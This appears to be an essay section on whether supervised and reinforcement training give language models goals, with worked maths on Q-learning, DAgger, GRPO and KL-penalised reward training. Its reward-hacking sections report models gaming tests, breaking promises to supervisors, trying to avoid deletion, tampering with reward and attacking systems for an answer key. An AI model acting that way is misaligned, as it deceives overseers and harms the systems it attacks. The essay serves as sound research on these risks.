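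When Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the result of a fair coin flip that determined the Assistant's task, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it generally gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result a probability of around 50%. A pure text predictor has no reason to expect a fair coin to favor the task the Assistant prefers, so the further training had also changed the model's predictions of text outside the Assistant's replies.

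Marks and colleagues discuss several explanations. On what they call the operating system view, the model is still a neutral simulation, and the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. The model may also have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster shown in online jokes wearing a friendly mask, the model itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's.

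Another, simpler explanation is that the model avoids the word "tails" only because it appears next to a description of mass poisoning. This possibility also complicated Murphy and Kinniment's experiment with offensive options. A test in which the model had to work out which result led to which task would help to rule it out.

Other evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Outside conversations, chat models usually show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do.

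A system could also pursue something that none of its characters wants. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In that case no character lies, but the system as a whole still conceals the results. Finding the goal would require examining how the model selects its characters as well as what the characters want.

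The coin-toss test doesn't show which part of Claude's further training produced the preference, because chat models typically learn from both recorded answers and rewards. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model by different methods. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses this kind of design, comparing supervised fine-tuning with training on preferred answers and with reinforcement learning. It also tests the models on questions the training didn't cover, where a model can't express a value just by repeating a learned answer.

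## Whether the same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning and mixed training

Butlin's case against goals in supervised learners depends on a contrast with reinforcement learning. The contrast fails if reinforcement learning doesn't produce goals either, or if the two methods are really the same procedure. Developers also combine them. *CUA-Master* (2026), for example, describes training a model to operate a computer, first by supervised fine-tuning on recordings of verified successes and then by reinforcement learning in working computer environments.

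### Policies and agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the systems they train "agents". The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks this word assumes that the systems pursue goals before anyone has checked. He compares it to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". Training produces a network that, together with a rule for picking one output from its probabilities, maps inputs to outputs. The neutral term for this mapping is a "policy". A policy may plan towards a goal that it represents internally, or it may be a collection of reactions to situations.

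Researchers were already using the word "agent" by 1995, before deep learning, so their choice of word was not based on finding planning inside trained networks. Abel and colleagues point out that the field still has no standard mathematical model of an agent, though it has several of environments. They quote a textbook by Sutton and Barto that describes a reinforcement learner as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This describes the learning algorithm well enough, but it is a further claim that the resulting network is trying to increase its reward.

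Turner considers several reasons for thinking that reinforcement learning favours planning, such as that it can strengthen behaviour nobody could demonstrate, like a simulated robot's backflip, and that a policy's current behaviour affects its later training data. Turner finds most of these reasons weak. A commenter offered what seems a better reason. Prediction training scores every output, so it quickly corrects any internal goal that makes predictions worse, whereas a reward at the end of a long episode constrains much less how the system gets there. Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning combines abilities from earlier training and directs them at goals, but regards this as a question for experiments.

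Turner's objection does little to weaken Butlin's account, even though Butlin set out to justify the field's use of "agent". On that account, DQN has a goal even if it is only a set of reactions, because it learned those reactions from consequences. The objection matters more to anyone who infers internal planning from the fact that a system learned from rewards.

### Reward as a shaping force and as an aim

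Turner also disputes the common assumption that a system trained on reward will want reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever calculations led to the reward, such as those for recognising rubbish and gripping it. If the robot later works out that the button produces the reward, its training still hasn't strengthened any calculation aimed at pressing it. The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of tidying up.

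Turner disputes the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that seek it, on the grounds that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a certain spot, and that spot is the only red thing around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the spot and seeking red things equally.

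This argument applies mainly to methods in which reward only determines how the weights change. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* mentions the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. R-Max is a clear case because it chooses the route with the most predicted reward.

Language models also weaken the argument, because Turner had assumed that a system would learn about reward only after acquiring other aims. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before its reward training begins, so it may think about them early on, and training can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner accepts this, but still predicts that ordinary reward training alone won't produce a system that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

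### Learning the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning can produce a goal that differs from both the reward and the designers' intention. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure as competently pursuing an undesired goal that gave good results in training but gives bad ones in new situations. It can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly. In a well-known example, a system earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

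Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a supervised counterpart, a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. In both cases, the training examples did not distinguish the intended feature from another one. The runner seems more like a system with a goal, since it makes its way through a whole level. But "it keeps going right" describes it about as simply as "it wants to reach the right-hand end", so it may be a borderline case like the thermostat.

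### Reward hacking

Recent evidence mostly concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* reported in 2025 that leading models did this even though they could tell that their developers didn't want it. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train models in four environments with different loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

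Hacking does not by itself show that a model wants reward, because the model may have learned only a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. To distinguish these possibilities, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on artificial documents in which graders reward a certain style of code and the developers prefer its opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards what the graders reward.

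They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one.

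This is better evidence of a goal than a high score, because the model changed its means when its beliefs about what would earn reward changed. Supervised fine-tuning can produce this disposition too. Højmark and colleagues also used it to train three versions of an open model, each to please a different authority. On short coding tasks, the version trained to please the grader had a large gap in the grader's favour.

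Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably try to please graders as an end in itself, but notes that the test can't rule out an ulterior aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward in the current episode is only one of several similar aims a model might acquire. A discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* notes that the released o3 scored lower than the versions saved during reinforcement learning, and suggests that safety training had removed or hidden the tendency to seek reward.

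### Whether reward hacking spreads

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of the models learned to hack, but their misbehavior in other tests was uneven. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. In one setting, the largest model behaved better after reinforcement learning than before.

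Some of the misconduct came from supervised training. Two of the four models behaved worse after training on documents that described the hacks, before they received any rewards. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* likewise reports that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of minor hacks led to other misconduct, including attempts to avoid deletion. The spread from hacks to other misconduct therefore resembles the emergent misalignment that follows supervised training on bad advice or insecure code.

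At Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, used reinforcement learning to train a large model on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its reward and made unauthorized attacks on computer systems to get an answer key. The version they started from never made such attacks. The trained model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader or no opportunity to gain reward by misbehaving. They found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current episode. Its apparent aim covered about the same span as the scoring, as we would expect if scoring over episodes shapes goals. But this was one model, and the tests could have missed longer-term aims.

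### Supervised steps in reinforcement learning

Although reinforcement learning can produce goal-like behaviour, many of its individual steps are supervised. Q-learning's temporal-difference update, for example, is a regression, meaning that it fits an estimate to a target number. The target is

y = R + γQ(s′, a′)

and the update reduces ½(y − Q(s, a))² while treating y as fixed. In the third episode of the two-door maze, the target for the left door was 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the current estimate was 0.5. Moving halfway to the target gives 3, exactly as before. A supervised learner given "left door, 5.5" as an example would make the same update.

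But the target starts at 1 in the first episode and eventually reaches 10 as the learner finds out what is in the box. This satisfies Butlin's criterion, whatever the form of the loss, because the learner's experience of what follows an action determines the target.

AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, takes this further. Its network, like Leela's, learns to match a search program's move probabilities and the results of the games. Call the network's own probabilities p and its estimate of the result v, the search's probabilities π, and the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the loss used by AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as

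(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first two terms compare the network's outputs with targets, and the last keeps the weights small. If the network estimates a result of 0.1 and the player wins, the first term is 0.81. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search changes these to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second term is then about 1.14, and would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search.

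*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains how fitting these targets leads to stronger play. Search improves on the network's moves as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. The network then learns the improved moves, so the next search starts from a better network. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero surpassed the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training.

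AlphaZero meets Butlin's criterion because the results of its own games and searches shape what it learns. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues examined learned from an earlier network's searches instead, so on Butlin's account it is a mimic without a goal, even though it looks ahead.

### Imitation with the learner in control

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an imitation method in which the learner's outputs do affect its later inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced it and tested it on a racing game, with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) summarises the method in two steps. First, a mixture of the expert π\* and the current learner π̂ acts:

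πₜ = βₜπ\* + (1 − βₜ)π̂ₜ

The expert's share, βₜ, shrinks over time. The expert then supplies the right action for every situation that came up, and the next learner trains on all the examples collected so far:

π̂ₜ₊₁ = the policy that minimises Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), π\*(sᵢ))

Suppose the learner drifts onto the grass at a bend. A good driver's recordings contain no pictures taken from the grass, but the learner's own driving produces them, and the expert labels them "steer back". The learner is therefore trained to recover, which looks like persistently pursuing a goal.

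By Butlin's criterion, the learner still has no goal. Each update compares its steering with the expert's for the same image, so the update would not encourage it to drive on the grass even if that made later images easier to label. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes DAgger as supervised learning with interaction, and *Physical AI* classifies training a policy to match action labels as supervised learning, even when the policy collected the data.

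### Fine-tuning on successful outputs

A more serious difficulty for the contrast comes from methods that let a model attempt a task, discard the failures and fine-tune it on the rest. For a reward R, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of

R ∇log π(output)

over the model's own outputs. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only the successes contribute, and each contributes the ordinary supervised gradient for that output. A small step of fine-tuning on the model's successes therefore moves the weights in the same direction as a step of reinforcement learning.

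*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) extends this to rewards of different sizes. Suppose three replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so training moves the model towards giving the second reply about 43% of the time and the third about 57%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the special case in which every example has a reward of 1 and the examples don't depend on the model.

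The match is only approximate if the outputs come from an earlier model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the two objectives using u, the new probability of an output divided by its old probability. Expected reward depends on u, while supervised fine-tuning in effect uses 1 + log u, which is never larger. The two are equal at u = 1. If an output becomes twice as likely, they are 2 and 1.69, and if it becomes ten times as likely, 10 and 3.3. Supervised fine-tuning thus maximises a loose lower bound on the reinforcement objective, a result that *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) credits to Qin and Springenberg.

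Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, is much the same as supervised learning. GRPO samples a group of replies to a question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If one reply in four is right, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. GRPO applies a reply's score equally to every word in it, whether or not the word mattered.

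One study compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with repeated fine-tuning that raised the probability of a model's correct replies and lowered that of its incorrect ones. On school mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with fine-tuning. The gap was larger for a smaller Qwen model on a number puzzle, where GRPO reached 71.4% and fine-tuning 65.9%. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also notes that fine-tuning on filtered replies can compete with reinforcement learning in some settings.

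Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also be similar in how they change a model's weights. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a similarity, and conjectures that reinforcement learning generalises better because it generates more varied data. *Physical AI* cites a robotics study in which reinforcement learning coped better than supervised fine-tuning with changes in meaning and execution, but not with visual changes. The two methods trained on different data, so this result is compatible with the conjecture.

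On Butlin's view, filtered fine-tuning can give a system a goal, even though its loss is supervised. Monte Carlo control can do so because the total reward of an episode determines which choices the system learns. Filtering whole episodes by their results likewise selects training examples according to the consequences of the choices in them.

If engineers use the same filtered recordings to train a different network, that network is a mimic. This is common in robotics. For example, *Physical AI* describes RLDG, in which specialist policies learn by reinforcement and a general-purpose model then trains on recordings of what they do. Other cases are harder to classify. In *CUA-Master*, each round of supervised training restarts from the same original weights with an enlarged set of recordings. If an earlier round's model made some of those recordings, we could regard the new model as the same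 learner improving or as a mimic of its predecessor. Butlin's account gives no criterion for when two models count as the same learner.

### Reward training as Bayesian updating

Training a language model on reward alone eventually makes it give a single best output every time. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, p₀, so that training maximises

E[R] − β KL(p‖p₀)

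where KL measures how far the new model p has moved from p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this amounts to updating the original model on evidence. The best policy, in the form given by *SuperHF* (2023), is

p\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model serves as the prior, and exp(R/β) measures how strongly the reward favours each output. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(p‖p\*), so maximising it means bringing p as close as possible to p\*.

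Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. The formula then gives a correct answer e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a wrong one, so the new model is right about 88% of the time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that training converges to this formula on the training questions.

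This makes reward training look like asking a predictor for a good answer, as one asks a Decision Transformer for a high score. But the formula describes only the end point of training, not how training gets there or how the model behaves on other questions. Without any training, someone could produce the same outputs by sampling many replies from the original model and choosing among them with the right probabilities. On Butlin's account, the trained model could have a goal and the original model lack one, even though the trained model's replies would be indistinguishable from those selected from the original. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also cautions that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

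### Whether a chatbot solves a bandit problem

Butlin excludes systems that solve bandit problems, in which outputs don't affect later inputs. Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO treats the training of reasoning models as a problem of this kind. The model receives a question, writes a reply and gets one reward at the end. Each word extends the text in a predictable way, so they regard the complete reply as a single action chosen from a vast number of possible ones.

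If a whole reply counts as one action, a chatbot rewarded once per reply has no goal by training history. If each word counts as an action, however, the chatbot's outputs affect its later inputs and the reward covers an episode of many actions, so it does have a goal. The training update is the same under both descriptions, so it can't be used to choose between them. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so rewarding the whole reply gives the same gradient as giving each word that same reward.

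Butlin's remarks support both views. Butlin treats a whole translated sentence as one output when discussing beam search, which suggests treating a chatbot's reply the same way. But Butlin later accepts chatbots trained by reinforcement on human judgements, even if the training covers only single replies.

Counting each word as an action seems better, because the network runs once per word and takes the words it has already produced as input. Suppose the model in the last example begins half its replies with "First" and half with "Obviously", and is right 90% of the time after "First" but only 10% after "Obviously". Under the formula for p\*, the new model begins with "First" about 80% of the time. "First" brings no reward by itself, so it becomes more likely only because of what tends to follow it. Every word gets the same credit, but that isn't a problem, since Monte Carlo control also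 credits each choice with the total reward that followed.

Another objection to treating the whole reply as one action is that we could equally treat a complete Atari game as one choice among ways of playing, which would make DQN a bandit learner. Butlin needs a rule for what counts as one output, or else whether a system has goals will depend on an arbitrary choice of description. The obvious candidate is a single run of the network. Under that rule, a chatbot that only gives one-word answers would still be a bandit learner.

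One could object that the words of a reply change only the text. This limits what the goal could be about, since a correct answer at the end of a reply is a much more immediate outcome than a later state of the world. The objection doesn't apply to agents that operate computers, because the results of their commands come back as inputs they didn't write.

### Self-supervised learning, evolution and planners

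Self-supervised learning on fixed text belongs with supervised learning. But the web now contains text written by earlier models, and people are more likely to publish outputs they find useful, so a new base model trains partly on outputs that people selected for their effects. This selection is weak and inconsistent, and the loss still measures only accuracy, but over several generations of models the process is slightly sensitive to the consequences of what the models write.

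Evolution selects for consequences over whole lifetimes, and no individual has to learn. Engineers can train networks in a similar way by making many variants of the weights, running each through a full game and keeping the best. In the maze, this would favour networks that go left. Whether the winning network has a goal on Butlin's account depends on whether change in a population counts as learning. The same question arises when population-based training selects among supervised learners.

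Planners given a model by their programmers are almost the reverse case. A route-finding program with a complete map represents a destination, compares routes to it and changes its route when the map changes. There is a good case that it has a goal if having one depends on interpretation or internal representation, but not if it depends on training history, because the program has learned nothing. Butlin says such planners have little autonomy. AlphaZero also plans with rules its programmers supplied, but it learns which positions are worth reaching.

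### The features that carry the argument

The table applies Butlin's criterion to the main cases, counting each word or joystick movement as a separate output.

| Training | Consequences affect what it learns | Scoring covers episodes | Learner produces the data | Goal by training history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised or self-supervised, fixed data | No | No | No | No |
| DAgger | No | No | Partly | No |
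| Bandit learning | Immediate reward only | No | Yes | No |
| Q-learning from its own play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning from others' records | Yes | Yes | No | Apparently yes |
| Fine-tuning on its own successful episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on another system's successes | Only through the choice of examples | Only through the choice of examples | No | No |

Producing one's own training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal. DAgger's learner helps produce its data but doesn't gain a goal by doing so. A Q-learner can learn entirely from other players' records and still credit earlier actions for later rewards. Butlin's argument therefore depends on the other two features together: the consequences of the system's actions affect what it learns, and the scoring covers whole episodes.

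Self-produced data also matters because a learner that tries things for itself can find a loophole that no demonstration contains, and rewards then make it more likely to use that loophole again. This helps explain why reward hacking is so persistent. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* adds that developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

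The fine-tuning rows show that a method's name may reveal little. Both kinds of fine-tuning can use the same loss and even the same recordings, and differ only in who made them. A developer who relies on supervised training to avoid goals therefore needs to know where the examples came from and whether anyone selected them by their results.
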